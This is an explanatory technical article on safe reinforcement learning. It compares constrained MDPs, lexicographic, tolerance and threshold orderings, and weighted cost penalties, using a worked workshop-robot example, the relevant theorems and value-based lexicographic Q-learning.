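# Constraints first, reward second: staged and lexicographic methods in safe reinforcement learning

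## What does it mean to put constraints before reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called reward, and training makes the actions that lead to more reward more likely. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, cost, which measures harm or rule-breaking, and looks for behaviour that earns reward without incurring too much cost. The methods described here keep the two numbers separate instead of subtracting a weighted cost from the reward. They first find behaviour that meets the safety constraints, then improve reward as far as the constraints allow. For a self-driving car, the usual example, *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts avoiding collisions first, obeying traffic rules second, and fuel economy or passenger comfort last.

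"In order" has several precise meanings, and they can recommend different behaviour in the same situation. Telling them apart takes some vocabulary.

### States, actions and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent picks an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing: $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state. The return of a policy is the expected total of its discounted future reward,

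$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive late. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

Almost every algorithm uses the value function and the Q-function. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onward under policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. Their difference, the advantage $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state. Every finite MDP has a deterministic optimal policy (*The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2024), so an agent that pursues reward alone never needs to randomise, but an agent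 that must also satisfy constraints may need to.

Many of the methods below adjust the policy directly. They write it as a function with adjustable parameters $\theta$, typically the weights of a neural network, and follow the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\big].$$

The method runs the policy, then raises the probability of actions that did better than average and lowers the probability of those that did worse. The same formula works for cost, with the sign reversed.

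Entropy measures how random a policy is. In state $s$ it equals $-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is zero for a deterministic choice and largest when all actions are equally likely. Entropy regularisation adds this quantity to the training objective as a bonus, with a weight $\alpha$ called the temperature. *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards* (2016) traces the idea to Williams and Peng, who added the bonus in 1991 to promote exploration. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains that the bonus amounts to subtracting the log-probability of each action from its reward, which makes rare actions look a little better than they are. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (2018) gives the best policy under the bonus as $\pi(a\mid s)\propto\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$, where the Q-function includes future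 bonuses. In staged training, a safety phase that ends in a nearly deterministic policy leaves little randomness for finding rewarding behaviour later, and an entropy bonus is one way to preserve some.

### A choice among three actions

A single decision is enough to show how the formulations differ. A robot has to carry parts across a workshop, and the cost is the chance that it hits something on the way.

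| Action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 6 | 0.1 |
| Fast | 10 | 0.5 |

There is one state and one step, so discounting has no effect, and a policy's return and cost are averages weighted by its action probabilities.

A policy that picks each of the three actions equally often earns an average reward of 5.33 at an average cost of 0.2. Relative to that average reward, the advantages are −5.33 for idle, +0.67 for careful and +4.67 for fast, so a policy-gradient step on reward moves probability mostly towards fast. A step that reduces cost moves probability away from fast and towards idle. With an entropy bonus, a policy trained only on reward still favours fast, but less strongly at higher temperatures. It picks fast 98% of the time at temperature 1, while at temperature 4 it picks fast 69% of the time, careful 25% and idle 6%.

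### A limit on cost

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a cost function $c_i$ and a cost limit $d_i$ for each kind of harm. With $C_i(\pi)$ for the policy's expected discounted total of $c_i$, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_i(\pi)\le d_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,m.$$

A policy that stays within every limit is feasible.

If the robot's cost limit is 0.2, always going fast exceeds it, and always going carefully earns 6 but uses only half the limit. The best policy picks careful 75% of the time and fast 25%, which has an expected cost of $0.75\times0.1+0.25\times0.5=0.2$ and earns 7 on average. Moving probability from idle to careful gains 60 units of reward per unit of cost, while moving it from careful to fast gains only 10. So the best policy moves all the probability to careful first, then uses the remaining 0.1 of cost to move some of it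 to fast.

Optimal policies typically need to randomise, but the number of constraints limits how much. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) proved that a feasible problem with $M$ constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one.

If the robot must commit to a single action, its best choice is careful, with 6. Designers may insist on such a commitment because, as Szepesvári (2020) points out in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a system that acts at random raises questions of accountability and explainability, for a website's customers as much as for an autonomous car. But Szepesvári also shows that the best deterministic policy can fall short of the best random one by as much as the whole gap between the best and worst policies. Even checking whether some deterministic policy meets the limits is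 NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

A CMDP limits only an average, which is weaker than it may sound. The 75/25 policy is feasible, yet one time in four it picks an action with an even chance of a collision. The average also runs over starting states. In Szepesvári's example, an agent that starts on the left can stay put and earn zero on both signals, or move right and earn +1 on the main signal and −1 on the constrained one. An agent that starts on the right earns +1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the constrained signal must average at least zero. If the agent always starts on the left, it must always stay there. If it starts on the left three times in four, it may move a third of the time, and if it starts there half the time or less, it may always move. What the agent may do on the left therefore depends on how often it starts on the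 right, which is uncomfortable when harms in different states fall on different people.

### Slater's condition

Most CMDP theory assumes that the problem leaves some room. Slater's condition requires a policy $\bar\pi$ that meets every constraint with a margin $\xi>0$:

$$C_i(\bar\pi)\le d_i-\xi\quad\text{for all } i.$$

The robot satisfies it, since careful has a margin of 0.1 and idle a margin of 0.2.

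The condition matters because of Lagrange multipliers. A multiplier $\lambda$ is an adjustable price on cost: it rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls while the policy meets it. Primal-dual methods update the policy and the multipliers together, aiming for a balance point of

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)+\lambda\,(d-C(\pi)).$$

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that with bounded rewards and Slater's condition, the optimal value of this priced problem equals that of the constrained one. The condition also keeps the price finite. At the optimal price $\lambda^*$ no policy can score above the constrained optimum $J^*$, and that includes $\bar\pi$, so $J(\bar\pi)+\lambda^*\xi\le J^*$ and therefore

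$$\lambda^*\le\frac{J^*-J(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

For the robot, the careful policy gives a bound of $(7-6)/0.1=10$, and the idle policy gives a looser bound of 35. An algorithm can use such a bound to keep the multiplier from growing too large. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026), which treats long-run average reward instead of discounted reward, proves that the values are equal without Slater's condition but still assumes the condition to bound the multiplier.

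*A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) considers it mild to assume that some policy can beat the limit by a margin, because slightly loosening a limit that some policy can meet always creates that margin. This reasoning is fair when the limit is a judgement call, but less reassuring when the limit is zero harm, because no policy can cause less than zero harm.

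### The strict order

A lexicographic order compares options as a dictionary compares words, by the first entry in which they differ. With one cost and one return, policy $\pi$ beats policy $\pi'$ if

$$C(\pi)<C(\pi')\quad\text{or}\quad\big(C(\pi)=C(\pi')\ \text{and}\ J(\pi)>J(\pi')\big).$$

Reward matters only among policies that tie exactly for the lowest cost. The robot's optimal policy is therefore to always choose idle, with reward 0, because any probability of choosing careful or fast adds cost. A CMDP with its limit set to the lowest attainable cost has the same solution.

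The strict order does not require the designer to set a limit. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is useful when a designer wants a policy to be as safe as possible but doesn't know how safe the environment allows it to be. The optimal policies are also simpler. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, proved that in finite problems with discounting, a strict lexicographic objective always has a single deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. In a CMDP, the optimal policy may have to be random and may depend on the starting state.

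Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to an axiom of rational choice called Independence: if careful is better than idle, then mixing each with the same share of some third option should not reverse the preference. The CMDP breaks this axiom. When the options are compared unmixed, careful beats idle by 6 to 0. But if the robot goes fast 40% of the time in both cases, idling for the other 60% gives a cost of exactly 0.2, which is feasible, while being careful for the other 60% gives 0.26, which is not, so the preference reverses. Under the strict order, idle is preferred in both comparisons, so there is no reversal.

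A strict order is rigid. The robot gives up 6 units of reward to avoid a cost of 0.1, and it would do the same to avoid a cost of 0.0001. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that such objectives suit only cases where no trade-off is acceptable, and that these may be uncommon in practice. Exact ties are also rare, and if one policy is uniquely safest, the reward has no influence. If the strict order is written as a constraint, with the limit at the lowest attainable cost, Slater's condition fails because no policy can go below the limit. Skalse and colleagues encounter this problem in their policy-gradient method and add a small allowance to the limit, which shrinks during training, so that some policy always stays strictly below it.

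### A tolerance below the best

One repair is to let near-ties count as ties. Fix a tolerance $\delta\ge0$, keep every policy whose cost is within $\delta$ of the lowest attainable, and maximise reward among those:

$$\Pi_1=\{\pi: C(\pi)-\min_{\pi'}C(\pi')\le\delta\},\qquad \max_{\pi\in\Pi_1}J(\pi).$$

Skalse and colleagues define the general case as a sequence of such sets, each chosen from the policies that remain after the previous objective. A tolerance of zero recovers the strict order. For the robot, a tolerance of 0.1 makes the careful policy best. A tolerance of 0.2 allows the 75/25 mix, because the lowest attainable cost is zero.

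Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, introduced a version of this tolerance, called "slack", because they found the plain lexicographic order too rigid. Their algorithm applies the tolerance to individual actions, so it has to be much smaller. An agent that falls short by $\eta$ at every step loses up to $\eta+\gamma\eta+\gamma^2\eta+\dots=\eta/(1-\gamma)$ in total. To keep the total within $\delta$, each action may fall short by only $(1-\gamma)\delta$. At $\gamma=0.99$, a total tolerance of 0.2 allows a shortfall of only 0.002 per action.

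### A fixed threshold

The other repair sets a level beyond which further improvement stops counting. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, worked it out using the story of Leibniz's ass, which stands between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, someone may steal the other, so the greedy ass never moves and starves. Their compromise is to minimise thefts subject to eating enough to survive. Food counts only up to a critical amount, so all the policies that keep the ass alive tie on food, and the best of them is the one with the fewest thefts. Gábor and colleagues explain that they use a cut-off because lower-ranked criteria are useful only if the main one has several solutions.

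Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, state the general order for rewards. For costs, with the signs flipped, it replaces each $C_i(\pi)$ by $\max(C_i(\pi),d_i)$ and compares policies by

$$\big(\max(C_1,d_1),\ \dots,\ \max(C_m,d_m),\ -J\big),$$

where the smaller entry wins at the first difference. Tercan and Prabhu contrast thresholds with tolerances through a journey. A tolerance is "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could"; a threshold is "in 30 minutes". If the fastest possible trip takes 20 minutes, the tolerance allows 24 and the threshold allows 30. If traffic raises the fastest trip to 40 minutes, the tolerance stretches to 48, and no route meets the threshold. A tolerance on harm would stretch in the same way as the environment became more dangerous.

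When some policy meets every limit, the threshold order and the CMDP have the same optimal policies, provided both use the same starting states to evaluate them. All feasible policies tie on the clipped costs and rank above all infeasible ones, so the best policy is the feasible one with the highest reward. The ranking of the constraints then doesn't matter. With a threshold of 0.2, the robot's best policy is again the 75/25 mix.

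The CMDP and the threshold order differ when no policy can meet the limits. Suppose the robot can no longer idle and the limit is tightened to 0.05. The CMDP now has no solution, but the threshold order still ranks careful above fast, because 0.1 is less than 0.5, and so recommends the least harmful policy available. When several limits can't all be met, their ranking determines which ones are relaxed. Tercan and Prabhu describe a direct procedure that solves a CMDP with only the most important constraint, then adds the next, and continues until the problem becomes infeasible. The order then minimizes the first cost whose limit can't be met, while keeping within the limits already secured, and uses anything ranked lower only to break ties.

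The term "lexicographic MDP" means different things in different papers. Shakerinava and colleagues use it for the strict order, Wray and colleagues for the order with a tolerance, and Tercan and Prabhu for the order with thresholds.

### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

Each of the four formulations applies to a single policy, but training produces a long sequence of policies. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) distinguishes two "commonly conflated" settings. Safe convergence requires only the final policy to satisfy the constraints, while safe exploration requires every policy to satisfy them throughout training.

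The difference can be large. Suppose the robot goes fast on its first 10,000 trips and then settles on the 75/25 mix. The final policy is feasible, but by then the robot has had about 5,000 collisions, when a limit of 0.2 per trip would have allowed 2,000. Although this doesn't matter in a simulator, it makes a guarantee of safe convergence close to worthless in a workshop with people in it.

Putting constraints first does not by itself make exploration safe. The agent usually has to learn from experience which actions are costly, and an untrained policy may start outside the limit. The robot's even three-way mix, for example, would exceed any limit below 0.2. Skalse and colleagues state that their algorithms learn a safe final policy but do not guarantee safety during training. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by training on recorded data, so the intermediate policies never act in the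 world.

Even in the weaker promise, "final" can mean two things. Some theorems apply to the average of all the policies that training produced, and others to the last iterate, which is the policy training ends with. If the robot's training cycles through three rounds of the careful policy and one of the fast policy, the average is the optimal mix, with a cost of 0.2, but the last iterate may be the fast policy, with a cost of 0.5.

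### What counts as staged

The formulations define a goal, and staged training is a way to reach it. Staged training takes several forms, and the form a method uses need not match the goal its name suggests.

The most literal way to put constraints before reward is to train in separate phases. Yang and colleagues first train a policy to minimise cost, then fine-tune the same network for reward within a cost limit. If we ignore their requirement that the policy stay close to the recorded data, the first phase would lead the robot in our example to idle, and the second would aim for the 75/25 mix. They call the method lexicographic, but its target is the CMDP optimum, and the order applies to the training. They add that the two phases can also alternate within each pass over the data.

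Using different learning speeds has a similar effect to training in stages, without a break between phases. Skalse and colleagues update one policy on all objectives at once, but shrink the step sizes faster for lower-priority objectives. If the safety step at time $t$ were $t^{-0.6}$ and the reward step $t^{-0.9}$, the reward step would be about an eighth of the safety step after 1,000 updates and a sixtieth after a million. The safety objective then has time to converge again after each small reward update.

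In step-by-step switching, each update reduces cost if the current policy is over the limit and otherwise improves reward. Milosevic and colleagues describe a recovery mechanism of this kind in an earlier algorithm, C-TRPO, whose normal update is undefined outside the feasible set. When the policy leaves that set, C-TRPO ignores reward and only minimises cost. To avoid switching rapidly between the two modes, it also uses hysteresis, which means that it does not resume the normal update as soon as the policy is back within the limit.

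## Why not fold safety into a single reward?

The simplest way to combine reward and cost is to subtract one from the other. The designer picks a weight $w$, charges the agent $w$ for every unit of cost, and trains it on the single signal that results:

$$r_w(s,a)=r(s,a)-w\,c(s,a).$$

A policy's return on this signal is $J(\pi)-w\,C(\pi)$. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the problem is then an unconstrained MDP, which standard algorithms can solve. Solving it requires no second Q-function, multiplier or separate phases, and it always has a deterministic optimal policy.

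Sometimes the weighted sum is also the correct objective. Tercan and Prabhu, who argue for thresholds, accept that weighting can be the better choice when the objectives share a unit such as money. If a collision costs the workshop 30 in repairs and a delivery earns its reward in the same currency, $w=30$ is right. Careful nets 3, idle nets 0 and fast loses 5, so the robot should be careful.

### A weight that is large enough

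In a finite problem that the designer knows completely, a large enough weight even reproduces the strict lexicographic optimum. Fix the starting states. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so let $C_{\min}$ be the lowest cost among them, $g$ the gap between $C_{\min}$ and the next-lowest cost, and $D$ the difference between the highest and lowest return. Let $\pi^*$ be the lexicographic optimum. Any deterministic policy $\pi$ that is not among the safest costs at least $C_{\min}+g$ and earns at most $D$ more than $\pi^*$, so

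$$J(\pi)-wC(\pi)\;\le\;\big[J(\pi^*)-wC_{\min}\big]+(D-wg).$$

If $w>D/g$, the last bracket is negative and $\pi$ scores below $\pi^*$. The safest policies all have the same penalty, so the weighted sum ranks them by reward, as it should. Allowing random policies doesn't change this, because the score of a random policy is an average of the scores of deterministic ones. Dividing $D$ by the smallest non-zero cost gap between any two deterministic policies gives a weight at least as large, so that also suffices.

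For the robot, $D=10$ and $g=0.1$, so any weight above 100 works. The bound is cautious, as the scores show:

| Weight | Idle | Careful | Fast | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5.5 | 7.5 | Fast |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Careful and fast tie |
| 30 | 0 | 3 | −5 | Careful |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | −20 | Idle and careful tie |
| 100 | 0 | −4 | −40 | Idle |

Below 10 the best action is fast, between 10 and 60 it is careful, and above 60 it is idle.

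Shakerinava and colleagues concede that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. The derivation also needs the problem to be finite. Suppose the robot can choose any speed $v$ between 0 and 1, with reward $10v$ and collision chance $0.5v^2$. If safety strictly comes first, the optimum is to stand still. But for any weight $w$ above 10, the reward minus $w$ times the collision chance is highest at $v=10/w$. With a weight of 100, the robot moves at a tenth of full speed and has a collision chance of 0.005. No finite weight is large enough to stop it, because there is no smallest gap between collision chances. In practice the difference may not matter, since 0.005 is small and a larger weight makes it smaller.

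### The mixture that no weight singles out

Weights work less well when there is a cost limit. With a limit of 0.2, the robot's best policy is the 75/25 mix of careful and fast. At a weight below 10, the robot always goes fast, at a cost of 0.5. Just above 10, it is always careful, at a cost of 0.1. At exactly 10, the 75/25 mix is optimal, but so is every other mix, including always going fast. Unless the designer adds an entropy bonus, the training signal doesn't favour the one mix that exactly meets the limit.

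The weight of 10 is already the optimal Lagrange multiplier for this problem, so tuning it does not help. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains why with an analogy to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice expects to break even whatever she plays, but only playing each move a third of the time herself protects her if Bob then adjusts. Similarly, many policies are optimal at the right weight, but most of them violate the limit or leave some of it unused.

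Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example with more than one state. An agent patrols two regions joined by a hub. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the hub. From the hub it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability solves the task, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. A deterministic policy that starts at the hub always picks the same region and never visits the other. Since any fixed weighting has a deterministic optimum, no weighting can ensure that the agent learns to patrol both regions. The equal-probability policy is optimal only when all three places earn the same reward, in which case every other policy is optimal too.

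### The right weight depends on the environment

A designer who would accept a deterministic policy still has to find the weight. Computing $D/g$ requires the returns and costs of the deterministic policies, which is roughly what the agent is supposed to learn. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues similarly point out that the coefficients that bring the weighted problem close to the constrained one depend on transition probabilities the designer doesn't know.

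A weight tuned in one environment can fail in another, even making the robot less careful when the danger increases. Suppose the designer chooses $w=12$, at which careful driving scores 4.8 and fast driving scores 4. Then the floor becomes slippery. The collision chance of careful driving doubles to 0.2, while that of fast driving stays at 0.5. Careful driving now scores 3.6 and fast driving still scores 4, so retraining with the same weight produces a robot that always goes fast, because being careful now prevents fewer collisions. This is the correct response if a collision really is as bad as losing 12 units of reward. It is a failure if the designer chose 12 because it kept the collision chance near 0.1. Much of the disagreement over weighted sums is about whether the weight represents how bad the designer believes a collision is or is just a setting adjusted to reach a level of safety.

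Choosing an enormous weight for safety can cause two problems. The first is that the agent may do nothing. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), which sets the weights of a driving reward from a priority hierarchy, warns that giving progress the lowest weight risks an agent that always remains stationary. The second is that noise makes the best action harder to identify. At $w=50$, careful is still the robot's best action, with an average score of 1, but each trip scores either 6 or −44. It takes about 900 trips for the average to stand two standard errors above idling's score of zero, compared with about nine trips at $w=20$.

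Published driving rewards have erred in the other direction. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) estimated, for a set of published reward functions, how many kilometres per collision a policy must achieve before driving scores higher than staying parked. Even under the most risk-averse of them, driving scores higher for a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. This was probably unintended. A plausible explanation is that an untrained policy crashes so often that, with a realistic collision weight, it does best by not moving. The paper suggests starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. This is also staged training, but it puts progress before safety, so it should be done in a simulator.

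A fixed weight also fails if the reward grows too large. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, studies a small simulated world in which an agent can serve people who need water or pursue its own task, whose reward may grow without bound. A large enough fixed penalty can be enough if the agent's own values are bounded, but not for arbitrary values, which matches the requirement in the derivation above that $D$ be finite. Balogh instead uses a veto, which removes unacceptable actions before the agent compares rewards. If the reward for going fast rose from 10 to 1,000, a weight of 100 would no longer keep the robot idle, but a veto on going fast would still prevent that action.

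### What a single reward can rank

A scalar reward can identify the right best policy and still rank the other policies wrongly. At $w=100$ the robot's best policy is to idle, as the strict order requires, but the weighted sum and the strict order disagree about two worse policies. The first is always careful, with reward 6 and cost 0.1. The second goes fast 19% of the time and otherwise idles, with reward 1.9 and cost 0.095. The strict order ranks the second policy higher because its cost is lower. The weighted sum ranks it lower, at −7.6 against −4.

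Reversing this takes a weight above 820. If the robot goes fast 19.9% of the time instead, the weight must exceed 8,000, and the required weight grows without limit as the share approaches 20%. At exactly 20%, the costs tie and the careful policy ranks higher because it earns more reward. No weighted sum can reproduce the strict ranking, because the ranking flips abruptly where reward and cost both change smoothly.

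Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that the failure is general. A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action. Their main theorem is that if any Markovian reward ranks all policies in the same order as a multi-objective criterion, then some weighted sum of the original signals does too, so using a nonlinear combination instead doesn't help. Therefore, no Markovian reward reproduces the strict lexicographic order, except in degenerate cases such as two signals that always agree or always oppose each other. The same holds for the threshold order with one constraint, unless no policy exceeds the threshold, every policy meets it, or the two signals rank policies identically.

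The theorem assumes that the scalar problem keeps the same states, actions, dynamics, starting distribution and discount factor. A single reward can do more if the state also records the past. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost accumulated so far to the state and penalises every trajectory that breaks a constraint. As the penalty grows, the resulting policies satisfy the constraints. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the multipliers to the state and keep adjusting them while the agent operates, which lets the patrolling agent alternate between regions.

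The other assumption is that the whole ranking of policies matters. Skalse and Abate note that if a task means one desired deterministic policy, there is always a reward for it, which gives 0 for the policy's own action in each state and −1 for any other. But writing that reward requires already knowing the policy. They require the full ranking because training in complex environments rarely finds the optimum, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find. This is a good reason to care about the ranking, but it doesn't show how much harm a wrong ranking does. They leave open how much a scalar approximation might lose in the worst case.

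*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) also found tasks that no Markovian reward can express, along with efficient algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists and construct it if so. The broader claim at stake is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single scalar signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what it requires. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories, stated without reference to any environment. They also assume that one policy is better than another if, from some length onward, people would always prefer the histories it produces. A Markovian reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, then captures the goal if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms:

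- Completeness: the preference compares any two distributions, if only to call them equal.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option does not reverse their order.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some random mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. This factor is the discount.

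Strict priority violates continuity. Suppose a safe delivery is better than safe idling, and both are better than a collision. Continuity then requires some risk of collision at which attempting the delivery is exactly as good as idling. Under strict priority no such risk exists, because the delivery is better at zero risk and worse at any positive risk. Shakerinava and colleagues make this an axiom, "Safety First". They build on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and Independence, but not necessarily continuity, correspond to lists of utilities compared lexicographically. A CMDP breaks Independence and, as Bowling and colleagues show, can also violate continuity, so by this standard strict priority departs less from ordinary expected utility.

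*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals with no incomparable or incommensurable values. The theorems do not settle whether safety is incommensurable with reward, because that depends on what people want.

### When strict priority is the wrong preference

Most people would probably prefer the weighted sum's ranking in the comparison above. The strict order ranks the occasionally fast robot higher because its collision chance is 0.005 lower, even though it earns less than a third as much reward. People who drive to a restaurant accept a small risk of serious injury for a modest pleasure, but under a strict order they would stay home if home were even slightly safer. On this view, the failure of continuity is a reason to doubt strict priority.

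Measurement error makes the problem worse. After 1,000 careful trips, the estimate of the collision chance has a standard error of about 0.01. If another action is truly 0.001 safer, which one looks safer is largely a matter of luck. A strict order would still choose the one that looks safer, however much their rewards differ.

Tolerances and thresholds both address this, but they do not remove the trade-off. The robot still gives up 60 units of reward per unit of cost avoided when the limit is below 0.1, and 10 when it is between 0.1 and 0.5. A designer who picks a limit of 0.05 rather than 0.2 therefore makes the robot give up six times as much reward per unit of cost avoided, perhaps without knowing it. Still, people can debate a limit more easily than a weight because it is in units of harm. They can compare a collision rate with that of human drivers, but they have little to compare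 a weight of 12 with.

A limit also leaves all harm below it unpenalized. The 75/25 policy has twice the collision rate of the careful policy and earns only one more unit of reward, yet it ranks higher in the CMDP because both policies are feasible. A tolerance has the same effect within its margin, and its size is hard to choose for much the same reason as $g$. To guarantee the strict optimum, the value-based method of Skalse and colleagues needs a tolerance smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions in a state. They acknowledge that designers generally cannot determine this bound in advance.

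A designer can also combine a limit with a penalty, maximising $J(\pi)-wC(\pi)$ over the policies that meet the limit. With a limit of 0.2 and a weight of 12, the robot is careful in the original workshop because the penalty for the extra collisions outweighs the extra reward from going fast. On the slippery floor, the weight alone would make it go fast, but the limit rules that out, so it is careful there too.

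## How does an agent rank actions by safety first and reward second?

An agent that estimates reward and cost separately needs a rule for ranking actions by both. Value-based methods learn one Q-function per objective. In each state, the agent discards every action whose safety value is too far below the best available, then picks the remaining action with the highest reward value.

This filter uses only the current state, so it works when the right action depends only on that state. Shakerinava and colleagues showed that under a strict lexicographic order, a single stationary policy is optimal from every state, so the filter works there. With fixed thresholds, the right action can depend on more than the current state, and these thresholds cause most of the failures described below.

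In the literature, these methods maximise their objectives, so here $Q_1$ is the negative of the expected future cost and $Q_2$ is the expected future reward.

### The second Q-function depends on the first

Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$. After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s'$, the algorithm moves $Q(s,a)$ a little towards the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimate in $s'$. Running this update separately for each objective gives the wrong reward estimates, because they are calculated as if the agent will take the most rewarding action next, even if the safety estimates rule that action out. Gábor and colleagues fixed this in 1998 by restricting the second objective's update to next actions that are best on the first objective.

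They tested the idea on tic-tac-toe with a related algorithm that also learns a model of the game. The first objective was to win or at least draw, and the second was to finish quickly. Against opponents that played at least partly at random, the two-objective learner avoided defeat in 96% to 100% of the endings it could reach, compared with 74% to 76% for a learner with only the first objective. Most of the gain seems to have come from exploration. Untried moves started with a step count of zero, so they looked quick and the agent tried them. A single-objective learner with an explicit exploration rule did about as well.

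### Adding a tolerance

Wray and colleagues added the tolerance in 2015, for problems whose transition probabilities are known. Their algorithm, lexicographic value iteration, first computes the best attainable value of the first objective in every state. It then keeps the actions

$$A_2(s)=\Big\{a:\ \max_{a'}Q_1(s,a')-Q_1(s,a)\le\eta_1\Big\}$$

and computes the best value of the second objective using only those. Further objectives shrink the set in the same way. The per-action tolerance $\eta_i=(1-\gamma)\delta_i$, derived earlier, keeps the total shortfall on objective $i$ within $\delta_i$, measured against the best that the surviving actions allow.

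The order of the objectives can also depend on the state. In their driving example, a tired driver prefers roads on which the car can drive itself, with no tolerance. An alert driver puts travel time first, perhaps with some tolerance so that the route can include more self-driving stretches. If every state uses the same order, the usual argument for value iteration shows convergence. If the order varies, the values in one group of states depend on those in another, and the proof assumes that the group with the largest error settles first and then stays fixed. *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, by Wray and Zilberstein, extends the model to agents that cannot fully observe the state.

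This per-action tolerance is very cautious because it assumes the agent could fall short at every step. At $\gamma=0.99$, the filter excludes a shortcut that adds 0.1 to the cost, even if the robot would take it only once and the total tolerance is 0.2. Tercan and Prabhu consider such tolerances generally too tight to express what users want.

### One selection and one update

Skalse and colleagues removed the need to know the transition probabilities. Write $\Delta_1(s)$ for the set of all actions and $\Delta_{i+1}(s)$ for the actions in $\Delta_i(s)$ whose value $Q_i$ is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best in that set. Lexicographic Q-learning updates every table after each step:

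$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a)+\alpha\Big(r_i+\gamma_i\max_{a'\in\Delta_i(s')}Q_i(s',a')\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, not the temperature. Suppose the workshop robot is at a loading bay and its current estimates are as follows.

| Action | $Q_1$ (minus cost) | $Q_2$ (reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | −0.100 | 1.0 |
| Left aisle | −0.104 | 6.2 |
| Right aisle | −0.108 | 7.5 |
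| Centre aisle | −0.300 | 9.0 |

With $\tau=0.01$, the robot keeps every action with $Q_1\ge-0.110$. This removes the centre aisle, and the robot takes the right aisle, which has the highest reward of the three remaining actions. With $\tau=0.005$ it would take the left aisle, and with no tolerance it would wait. During training, with a small probability, it picks at random from all the actions, so it sometimes takes the centre aisle anyway.

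Now suppose the robot has just arrived at the bay from a corridor, earning a reward of 1 at no cost. For the action it took in the corridor, the old estimates were $Q_1=-0.12$ and $Q_2=5$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the reward estimate becomes

$$0.9\times5+0.1\times(1+0.9\times7.5)=5.275.$$

Ordinary Q-learning would have used the centre aisle's 9.0 and reached 5.41, counting reward that the safety filter will never let the robot collect.

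The safety estimate becomes $0.9\times(-0.12)+0.1\times0.9\times(-0.100)=-0.117$. This update uses the value of waiting at the bay, −0.100, because waiting is the safest action there, but the robot will actually take the right aisle, at −0.108. The first table therefore slightly overestimates how safe the agent's next action will be. This error is harmless when the tolerance is tiny but becomes important when the tolerance is larger.

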